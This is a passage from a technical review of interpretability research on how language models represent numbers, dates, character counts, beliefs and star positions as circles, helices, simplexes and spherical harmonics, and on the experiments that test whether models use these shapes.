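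Their theorem explains the difference using two matrices. For T = 10, the numbers fall into ten classes by last digit. The between-class scatter matrix S_B measures how far the average embedding of each class lies from the overall average. The within-class scatter matrix S_W measures how far individual embeddings lie from their class average.

Averaging over all numbers that end in 7 cancels every wave that does not repeat every ten numbers. When numbers are grouped by last digit, the total between-class scatter (the trace of S_B) therefore equals Φ/N, where N is the number of tokens and Φ is the combined power at period 10 and its fractions (5, 3.33 and so on). The total within-class scatter is the power at all other periods divided by N. A spectrum determines the total of each kind of scatter, but not which directions in activation space the scatter occupies.

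The theorem has two parts. In the first, Φ is zero, so the class averages coincide, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can do better than chance. This is slightly too strong. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the one-coordinate embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even and odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2, but a probe that labels negative values as even is right for four of the six. Power at the period is necessary for perfect separation, because a linear probe that separates the classes perfectly also separates their averages.

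The second part says that Φ can be as large as one likes while every linear probe stays close to chance. One of their examples uses the single coordinate

e(n) = 5·(last digit of n) + B·(n without its last digit)

With B = 0.03, 37 is at 35.09, 47 is at 35.12 and 38 is at 40.09. Numbers with the same last digit sit together in narrow bands, and a linear probe can tell the bands apart. With B = 31, 37 moves to 128, 38 to 133 and 47 to 159. Numbers with all nine other last digits now lie between the positions of 37 and 47. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, so its accuracy is about 11% at best. Changing B shifts all ten class averages by the same amount, so Φ is the same in both cases.

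With more than one coordinate, a probe can look for a direction v in which the classes are far apart relative to their internal spread. Its best result depends on the largest value of

(vᵀ·S_B·v) / (vᵀ·S_W·v)

On this measure, the LSTM scored about a hundred times lower than the transformer, despite its larger spike at period 10. The LSTM's within-class scatter was very uneven, with the largest spread in any direction 8,569 times the smallest, and this obscured the periodic signal. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembled that of the token frequencies, so its embeddings may contain little information about a number beyond how common it is.

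### Training choices that made remainders readable

To find which properties of the text matter, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer with parts of the data changed or hidden. The spikes remained after every change, but some of the changes lowered the probe scores.

| Change to the training data | Score for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
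| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The words around a number and the numbers near it both help. Even with a window of two tokens, where the model sees only the token before the one it predicts, the score is well above chance. Word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, scored 29.3 on the same text.

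Architecture made the largest difference. The LSTM scored at chance with both 4 and 12 layers. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, its score rose to 85 for n mod 2 and 39 for n mod 10. The unevenness of the within-class scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

**The optimizer**, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered less, and its effect depended on the network. For n mod 10, the transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2 scored 76.7 with Muon and 80.1 with AdamW.

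Scale also helped. Eight pretrained models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters all scored above 99 for n mod 10. For n mod 7, seven of them scored near chance, but the largest, DeepSeek-V3, scored 84.4. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8 for n mod 3. A helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 has no wave that repeats every three numbers, so these embeddings must contain periodic structure that Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula leaves out.

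In networks trained only on addition, the results depended heavily on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, both optimizers produced sharp spikes in the spectrum and nearly perfect scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted in one token, the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random start, and the scores stayed near chance. With several tokens, the network has to add each group of three digits modulo 1,000, plus any carry from the group to its right. This is the same task as the small networks' modular addition, with a different modulus. With one token, the sums in the training examples never wrap around.

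Fu and colleagues also trained networks on six-digit addition in other number bases. In base 15, the remainders that probes could read were those modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance. They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. A network can solve two smaller modular problems when the base splits into two smaller factors with no common divisor, as 10 and 15 do and 16 does not. This explanation fits all three bases, but 16 is the only base they tested that cannot be split this way.

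## Circles, spirals and simplexes for dates, positions and beliefs

Weekdays and months repeat as remainders do, so a language model might represent them with waves too. Engels and colleagues found circles for both when they used the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for any feature with more than one dimension.

The search relies on how such a dictionary represents a circle. Two directions could describe a circle, but nearly every point on it would then need both. Training penalises the autoencoder for each active feature, so it tends to learn many directions spread around the circle and use only a few at a time. Neighbouring directions are similar, so a program that groups the directions by similarity should put them into one cluster. Engels and colleagues then rebuilt the model's activations from one cluster at a time and examined the shape of the resulting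 points.

### Scores for features that do not split

A feature is reducible if its parts vary independently or are never active together. Real activations are noisy, so these conditions rarely hold exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced them with two scores for points in a plane.

- **The separability index** is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of the axes. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reveals about the other. It is zero for a bell-shaped cloud of points, once the axes line up with the cloud, and above zero for a circle at every angle.
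- **The mixture index** is the largest share of points that lie close to any single straight line. If f is a point, v a direction and c a shift, it is the maximum over v and c of the probability that |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²], with ε = 0.1. A feature made of two parts that never occur together scores high, because all the points where one part is inactive lie on a line. Seven points evenly spaced on a circle score only 29%, because a line can pass through at most two of them.

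An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 by the separability index times one minus the mixture index. The clusters for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years came 9th, 28th and 15th. Another way of combining the scores ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th.

The values in all three clusters lie in order around a circle, as do weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is active, which sets the circle's radius, so the shape is closer to a cone.

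Engels and colleagues had already picked out these calendar clusters by eye, so the ranks show that the scores agree with human judgement, but not that the scores alone would have found them. They found few other clusters they could interpret, and could not tell whether they had failed to understand some high-scoring ones, whether the method misses features, or whether models contain few features of this kind.

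A model can represent weekdays or months in a circle and still fail at calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing.

### Position vectors

GPT-2 also represents the position of each token on a curve. It learns one vector for each of 1,024 positions and adds the matching vector to each token's embedding. Engels and colleagues note that earlier work found these vectors form a helix. In the smallest GPT-2, three dimensions account for about 90% of the vectors' variance.

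A helix shows up as oscillation when one plots how similar two position vectors are against the distance between them. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, made this comparison for several models that learn their position vectors. The oscillation was strong in GPT-2, but other models had it only at some sizes:

| Model family | Oscillation present | Weaker or absent |
|---|---|---|
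| Galactica (academic papers) | 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion |
| OPT (general text) | 350 million | 125 million, and 1.3 billion or more |
| CodeParrot (Python code) | 110 million, in a different pattern from GPT-2's | 1.5 billion has another pattern again |

Size alone does not explain the oscillation, since the smallest OPT model lacks it and the next one up has it. Luo and Love think it may help models tell distant positions apart or may be an accident of training. Many current models, including Llama, have no learned position vectors and instead rotate vectors inside each attention head by fixed angles, so any periodicity there comes from the designers.

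### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict such a break, a model has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word, although it isn't given the lengths of its tokens. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the line has to break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would make 46 and fit.

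In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of its variance, and in the first three it looked like a helix. A linear probe recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, but it can't distinguish a straight line from a curve that rises steadily in one direction.

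The researchers found the curve using a crosscoder, whose dictionary contained ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and grow wider as the count rises. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks. Dictionaries of three different sizes divided the counts in much the same way, so the number of features seems less arbitrary here than it may be for curve detectors. However, some features split by line width.

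### Why the curve ripples

Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise between vector length and number of dimensions. If 150 counts lay on a straight line, far enough apart to be told apart despite noise, the largest would need a very long vector. Giving each count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends back and forth through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct without long vectors.

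Their mathematical model of this uses points on a circle, which avoids the complication of a first and last count. Ideally, each point's vector would be similar to those of its neighbours and at right angles to all the others. The table of similarities then has rows that are shifted copies of one another, so its eigenvectors are Fourier waves. Squeezing the vectors into five dimensions in the best possible way keeps the constant and the two slowest waves, each with a cosine and a sine. If these have equal strength, the similarity of two points separated by an angle x is

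(1 + 2cos x + 2cos 2x)/5

This similarity is 1 at x = 0, −0.2 a quarter of the way round and 0.2 on the opposite side. The fall below zero followed by a rise is called ringing, and the model's count vectors show it too. The theory explains this general property of the curve but does not give a formula for the curve itself, which Gurnee and colleagues describe using averages and features.

### Estimating the distance to the margin

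At the line-break tokens, the model also stores the width of earlier lines on a curve like the one for the current count. Attention heads compare the two. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and an earlier token's vector by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much the head attends to the earlier token.

Before these multiplications, the vector for each count is most similar to the vector for an equal width, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After them, it is most similar to the vector for a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues call this twisting the curve. It works like the clock calculation, where turning a point by a fixed angle adds a fixed number. If the counts and widths lay on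 a straight line, their dot product would be the count times the width, which has no peak near the margin.

One such head cannot measure the remaining space on its own. The first, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Three heads with different offsets can measure it together, because each head's output varies most over a different range and the three outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions.

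The model, near its end, represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. When the two vectors are added, a plane separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text, scores based on this plane ranked a random line break above a random other token 91% of the time.

Attention heads also do most of the counting. Each of five heads in the first layer attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough token count, which the head converts to characters at about four per token and adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. The five outputs together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and adding six more heads, most from the second layer, raises this to 0.97.

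### Changing the count and misleading it

Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that hold the count curve and compared this with removing random dimensions. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. In the "aluminum" text, they also replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Replacing it only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a break. The model therefore uses those dimensions, but because the test substitutes measured averages, it can't distinguish between formulas that pass near them.

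Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, also attend to the characters "@@" in listings of code changes, where "@@" marks the start of a section. To further test the account of the heads, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text while keeping the line length the same. The heads attended to it as well, and the model no longer clearly predicted a line break.

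They then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, but a few, mostly code or punctuation used as separators, lowered it a lot. Sequences that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower it more. Inserting "@@" also misled the model when it had to say directly which of two lines was shorter. Knowing what the heads attend to had let the researchers predict an error that would be hard to guess from the task. That is better support for their explanation than a good fit to the activations.

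The account leaves out the neurons, which affect the count about a quarter as much as attention does, and does not explain how the model combines several earlier lines into one width. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without features, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

### An ideal helix for another model

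Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, looked for the same curve in Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public. The average activations for counts up to 150 lay mostly in three dimensions, which held 96.8% of their variance. The researchers then wrote down an ideal helix, in which the count v sits at

(cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155)

For counts from 20 to 150, the helix explained 69% of the variance of individual tokens in the three dimensions that the probes read. The formula holds only locally. For counts from 20 to 300 it explained 18%, because the model's curve does not make a second turn. Even from 20 to 150, the helix covers only about five sixths of a turn, so no two counts share an angle and an arc would separate them equally well.

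Todd and colleagues then trained a small addition to the model's weights to move the average activation for each count towards the place on the helix given by the formula, without penalizing wrong line breaks. They measured the error as the number of characters between the predicted and correct line breaks, for widths up to 300. The table compares the helix with other targets.

| Training target | Average error (characters) |
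|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 9.0 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| Circle without the line | 8.2 |
| The count itself, read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Helix | 7.3 |
| The next token of wrapped text (ordinary training) | 4.6 |

The helix removed almost half of the error, but teaching the model the plain count did nearly as well. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right quantity, and only a little from the helical shape.

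Other tests weaken the case for the helix further. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, whereas copying the whole layer gave the full improvement, so training towards the helix must have changed other parts of the activations that matter more. Removing the three main dimensions of the curve raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, but removing the directions of the fitted helix had little effect up to that width and a larger effect beyond it. The training also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, while ordinary training left it at 64.9%.

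### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Every formula so far gives the positions of the values of a quantity, such as a month or a count. A model that predicts text may also have to represent uncertainty about a quantity it cannot observe, and probability theory specifies exactly what that representation should contain.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One of their examples has three states and emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who sees only the digits can assign a probability to each state. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state. If η is the list and T(x) is a matrix of the chances of emitting x and moving from one state to another,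 seeing x changes the list to

η′ = η·T(x) / (η·T(x)·**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the example, the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. After seeing a 1, the observer knows the process was not about to emit its fixed 0, and the probabilities become 1/3 that a fixed 0 comes next, 0 for a fixed 1 and 2/3 for a random digit. If the second digit is also a 1, a fixed 0 must come next, because only a fixed 1 followed by a random 1 can produce two 1s in a row.

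Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Triangles and their counterparts in other dimensions are called simplexes. In this example, a few digits are often enough to make the state certain, which puts the belief at a corner. In another process, Mess3, every token leaves some doubt about the state, and repeated updating scatters the possible beliefs over a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

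Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the tokens of Mess3. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the correct probabilities, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and when they fitted the map on only 20% of the data, it also appeared in the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map could not have created the fractal by itself.

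The Mess3 result could also be explained by next-token prediction, because Mess3's beliefs are a linear function of the next-token probabilities, which the network learns to output anyway. The researchers therefore tested a second process, which emits two random bits and then 1 if the bits differ or 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, and many of them predict the same next token but different later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The arrangement of beliefs appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers.

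A network does not have to represent beliefs this way. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with handwritten weights that solves the two-bit process perfectly without a linear map to its beliefs. They also did not test whether their networks update beliefs by the formula. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that intermediate layers can contain fractals related to the optimal one but different from it. They attribute the difference to limits that the transformer's design places on the updating.

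### Beliefs in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether pretrained language models do the same with a process that first appears in the prompt. They gave six open models 20,000-letter sequences, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of the hidden Markov models were new designs, unlikely to be in the training text.

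The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. In the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed. Replacing the belief coordinates with an unrelated point in the simplex made predictions much worse. Patching or steering them to the appropriate belief kept predictions about as accurate as those of the unmodified model.

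The models were still far from perfect predictors. The largest Qwen model that Balcells and colleagues tested typically predicted only as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters. Predictions read directly from intermediate layers were usually better, so they suggest that the activations hold more information than the outputs use. They also found that a probe trained on one process predicted another process's beliefs better than theory would allow if the activations held only the first process's beliefs, so some of what the probes read is common to several processes.

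*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that Shai and colleagues' experiments do not show that a model tracks beliefs in real text, because the hidden process in those experiments determines the whole language. It proposes hiding a variable with eight values in natural-looking text instead. It also distinguishes the shape of beliefs from the shape of the values. The weekdays form a ring of seven points, for example, while beliefs about which day it is would fill a six-dimensional simplex with seven corners.

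A simplex for all of English would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so Shai and colleagues expect a model to store its beliefs in some compressed form. We don't know what information that form preserves, and checking would be difficult because the correct beliefs require too much computation as the hidden process grows.

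## Predicting the shapes from word statistics

Many language models place months on a circle and years on a bent curve, though they learn only to predict text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives these shapes from counts of how often words appear near each other, without looking inside a language model. The symmetry behind these shapes comes from the way people write about dates and places, whereas the symmetry behind the Fourier waves in modular addition comes from the task.

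### From counts to vectors

The theory applies to word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from which words occur close together. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. If writers placed words at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i)·P(j). The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures how far real text departs from this:

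M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)) / (½·(P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j)))

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −2 if they never do.

Karkada and others had earlier shown that word2vec approximately learns vectors whose dot products match the entries of M. One can calculate such vectors directly from M's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector has one number for every word. Multiplying these numbers by the square root of the size of the eigenvector's eigenvalue (the constant by which M multiplies the eigenvector) gives one coordinate of every word's vector. An embedding with 1,000 coordinates uses the 1,000 eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in size.

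Karkada and colleagues calculated M from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. They took their embeddings from the eigenvectors instead of training word2vec, so their results for word embeddings depend on the earlier approximation.

### Why the months form a circle

The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the entry for two months depends only on the number of months between them. January and February then have the same entry as July and August, and so do December and January, because the calendar wraps around. Storan and colleagues checked this on 17 million words of Wikipedia and found that the average entry for each interval explained 87% of the variance in the entries.

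Under this assumption, each month's row of M is the previous month's row shifted one place, so M is a weighted sum of shifts. The Fourier waves are eigenvectors of these shifts, as in modular addition, and are therefore also eigenvectors of M.

The four seasons illustrate this. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.25 for opposite ones. Multiplying the slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) by the first row, (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5), gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the other rows give 0, −0.75 and 0. The result is the same wave multiplied by 0.75. The fastest wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), is multiplied by only 0.25. Seasons that are close in time have similar entries, so slow waves have larger eigenvalues and dominate the shape.

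To predict the size of each circle, Karkada and colleagues needed to know how the entries shrink with distance. An exponential fits the Wikipedia counts well, apart from the entries of each month with itself. If the year has length 2, the entry for two months a distance x apart is exp(−x/σ), plus similar terms for the same months in earlier and later years. The constant σ sets how quickly the association fades. For many evenly spaced points, the wave that completes n cycles a year forms a circle with a radius proportional to

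aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

With σ = 1, the exponential falls to 37% over six months. The first two values are √(2/10.87) = 0.43 and √(2/40.48) = 0.22, and the exact formula for 12 points gives 0.43 and 0.23. For any σ, the second circle is between half the size of the first and the same size. Storan and colleagues' measured eigenvalues imply a ratio of about 0.66.

The second circle explains a shape that researchers call a Pringle, after the potato crisp. As the months go around the main circle once, the third coordinate rises and falls twice, which bends the ring into a saddle.

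Two problems limit the fit. The formula predicts the relative sizes of the circles much better than their absolute sizes, because it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, and about half of them are negative when M is calculated from Wikipedia. Also, "May" is a common verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the axes for the word embeddings, and Storan and colleagues kept only the 16% of its occurrences that were next to a number or another month.

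Karkada and colleagues then compared the predictions with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. When the prompt was "The month of the year is" followed by a month, all 12 months formed a circle. When the prompt was only the month's name, May was out of place at every layer. They judged most of the matches between predictions and activations by comparing plots.

### Ripples and open curves

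Years do not wrap around, so the rows of M for the first and last years are not shifted copies of the others. Karkada and colleagues solved this case separately for the exponential. The coordinates are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. With σ = 1, the first three waves complete 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles between the first year and the last, and have strengths of 0.63, 0.41 and 0.28. The first two trace an open horseshoe. The weaker, faster waves add ripples by bending it back and forth in further dimensions.

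Gurnee and colleagues had explained the ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count differently, as a way to keep many values distinct in a few dimensions. Both explanations start from a table of similarities whose rows are shifted copies of one another, but Gurnee and colleagues use the table as an ideal for telling counts apart, while Karkada and colleagues derive it from text. Karkada and colleagues cite the character count as an example of what their theory explains, but the theory doesn't obviously apply, because the count is not a word in the training text and the model has to work it out.

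The embeddings for years from 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that they break the symmetry. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that entries depend only on the distance between two states. The strongest predicted patterns varied slowly across the map, and the patterns in the word embeddings and Gemma looked similar.

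The theory also explains why linear probes can read a year or a location from these curved shapes. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line. In the idealised case that Karkada and colleagues analyse, a linear probe using the first four frequencies explains about 87% of the variance in position, and each added frequency improves the estimate.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The months still form a circle in the right order even without data on how often they occur together. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence that mentions two months, but they actually set all 144 matrix entries for pairs of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then calculated embeddings with 1,000 coordinates for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The dot products of the months' vectors closely matched the deleted entries.

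Their explanation is that the frequency of many other words depends on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". In their model, each seasonal word i has a preferred time tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is highest at zero. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depends only on the difference between their preferred times, so all the seasonal words together have the same symmetry as the months.

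The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but the deletion always changes 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the strongest eigenvectors hardly change, and the months keep their positions along them. This holds only if the embedding has far fewer coordinates than there are words. With enough coordinates to match every entry of M, the vectors would also match the zeros left by the deletion.

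To test this, Karkada and colleagues built a small matrix from the 12 months and ten seasonal words, again with zeros for pairs of months. The months came out in the right order, but not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. Success with the seasonal words was likely because the researchers had chosen ones strongly associated with the months. Still, the result with number words shows that the procedure does not produce a circle from every vocabulary.

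### Chords and other symmetries

Storan and colleagues (October 2026) extend the theory from shifts to any finite group. They assume that exactly one operation in the group takes any given word to any other, and that M(i, j) stays the same when one operation moves both words. They prove that the coordinates of the word reached by operation g are then entries of the matrices ρ(g) of the group's irreps, each multiplied by

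√(λ·d/n)

Here n is the number of words, d is the size of the irrep's matrices, and λ is an eigenvalue calculated from M. The group determines the possible shapes, and the size of each depends on the text.

For the months, the irreps are the Fourier waves, and the theorem gives the same circles as before. Storan and colleagues compared the predicted and actual vectors in four dimensions, after aligning each of the two circles by rotation. The mean cosine similarity was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels. Both the prediction and the embedding came from the same counts, so the score measures how close the counts are to perfect symmetry and does not test the theory on new data.

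The second test uses music. A triad is a chord of three notes, and each of the 12 notes in an octave has a major and a minor triad. Transposition moves a chord up by a number of semitones, and inversion mirrors it, which turns major into minor and minor into major. Together these make 24 operations, which combine in the same way as the rotations and reflections of a regular 12-sided polygon. The result depends on the order of the operations, so some of the group's irreps have two-by-two matrices.

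Storan and colleagues counted how often each pair of chords occurs within three places of each other in 371 Bach chorales. The full matrix for 24 triads has 300 independent entries. If the symmetry is assumed, only 19 remain, and they still explain 82% of the variance. The theory then predicts that the major triads lie on a circle and the minor triads on another circle of the same size in the same plane, turned by a fixed angle.

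In the strongest plane, each semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. Seven semitones turn it by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords seven semitones apart, such as C, G, D and A, are neighbours. Musicians already call this arrangement the circle of fifths. The mean cosine similarity with the prediction was 0.98 in this plane, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels. In the next two planes it was 0.94 and 0.80.

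A harder test used one set of chorales to predict the embeddings from another set. The symmetric matrix scored 0.89 after learning from only 12 chorales, while the matrix without the symmetry needed about 50 to do as well. When both learned from half of all the chorales, the matrix without the symmetry did slightly better.

The circle of fifths also appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. For this comparison, Storan and colleagues estimated the sizes of the circles from ChordBERT's own activations and chose a layer with one of the clearest patterns. The result shows that the activations have the symmetry, but not that counts from the chorales predict the activations.

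### A sphere of stars

The third test concerns a disagreement about how language models represent the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported in *Sky sphere representation in language models* (July 2026) that the models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. They gave seven open models 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", for 188 objects. They fitted a linear map from the top principal components of the activations to each object's three coordinates on the celestial sphere, and tested it on objects left out of the fit.

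At the best layers, the map explained 65% to 85% of the variance in six of the models, and the median error fell to between 12 and 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the map usually found roughly the right region of the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tested for a flat star chart and found no sign of one. Such a chart would have a break where the sky's equivalent of longitude goes from 360 degrees back to 0. A star's distance from the centre of the sphere did not reliably reflect its real distance from Earth. The paper left open whether word co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

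Storan and colleagues reanalysed the same activations. In their theory, if the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the coordinates should be spherical harmonics. These do on a sphere what sines and cosines do on a circle. For a point (x, y, z) on a sphere of radius 1, and leaving out constant factors, the first two degrees are:

| Degree | Functions | Number |
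|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z | 3 |
| 2 | xy, yz, xz, x² − y², 3z² − 1 | 5 |

Functions of higher degree vary faster across the sphere. For example, the last function of degree 2 is 2 at both poles and −1 at the equator, so it separates the poles from the equator but not from each other. Degree 3 has seven functions.

Plotting the three functions of degree 1 gives an ordinary sphere. A linear fit to x, y and z can recover only those three, so it would produce a sphere whether or not the higher degrees were present. With the higher degrees, the objects lie on a surface that bends through more dimensions, as the months' ring bends into a Pringle. If degrees 1 and 2 contributed equally, two objects 90 degrees apart would have a similarity of −0.25 and opposite objects a similarity of 0, compared with 0 and −1 on a plain sphere. Removing only the sphere's three coordinates from the model's activations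 would leave the other harmonics in place.

Storan and colleagues say the representation is spherical harmonics, not a sphere. This overstates the disagreement, because the degree-1 harmonics trace out a sphere. The earlier description of a sphere had the right coordinates but was incomplete.

They report harmonics in order of degree, from 1 to 3, in five of the seven models, but the components they list include degree 3 in only three of those five. The angle between objects explains only 40% to 58% of the variance in similarity in the five models. Among the other directions, one of the strongest separates stars from constellations, as Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found.

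Storan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the text of four old guides to the night sky, 131,000 words in total. The table gives the mean cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions, with the value for shuffled objects in brackets.

| Source | Degree 1 | Degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2, activations | 0.92 (0.12) | 0.73 (0.17) |
| Four star guides, word counts | 0.55 (0.22) | 0.39 (0.27) |

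The star guide result is weaker evidence than it looks. Storan and colleagues picked the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their counts correlated with the cosine of the angle between objects, which is the degree 1 pattern. For degree 2, 5% of the shuffled trials scored 0.35 or more, which is only slightly below the guides' 0.39. A general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large showed no correlation with position, partly because many star names have other meanings.

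In simulations with perfectly symmetric counts, a text as short as the four guides usually scored between 0.27 and 0.56 for degree 1. Matching Mistral's 0.92 took 32 to 64 times as much text. A large model could easily have been trained on that much text about stargazing, but nobody has measured these counts in a model's training data.

### From word embeddings to language models

The theorems are about word embeddings. The evidence that the theory extends to language models is that their activations often have the predicted shapes. Karkada and colleagues suggest that these models learn the statistics of word pairs first and build on them, but they have not proved this for a transformer. Storan and colleagues add that the theory applies only to families of words with roughly symmetric statistics, which many families lack.

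A word embedding also gives each word one vector, whereas a language model's activations depend on the whole prompt. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich used prompts such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the sphere disappeared almost completely from the top eight principal components. Word counts alone do not predict how prominent a shape will be for a given prompt.

The theory does not cover whether a model uses these shapes, and the results for stars are a reason not to assume that it does. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked directly, models that could reason before answering gave most stars' coordinates to within one degree, far more precisely than anyone could read them from the sphere. One of these models, gpt-oss-120b, had the weakest sphere of the seven but still placed over 70% of the objects it was asked about to within a degree.

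## Interventions that test whether models compute with the shapes

Ablation, patching and steering can test whether a model computes with a shape that fits its activations. The first such experiments on calendar and number shapes seemed to confirm that models do. Later experiments confirmed that the shapes carry information, but some found that models do less with them than the fits had suggested.

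### Swapping in a fitted circle or helix

Engels and colleagues tested their weekday and month circles on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Both models did little better than guessing on the same kind of problem written in numerals, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

The experiment left the text unchanged but replaced the activation at the day's token with an artificial one. The new activation combined the position of a different day on an ideal circle, (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)) for day number d, with the average activation over all prompts, which filled the remaining dimensions. The position on the circle was therefore the only thing at that token that indicated the day.

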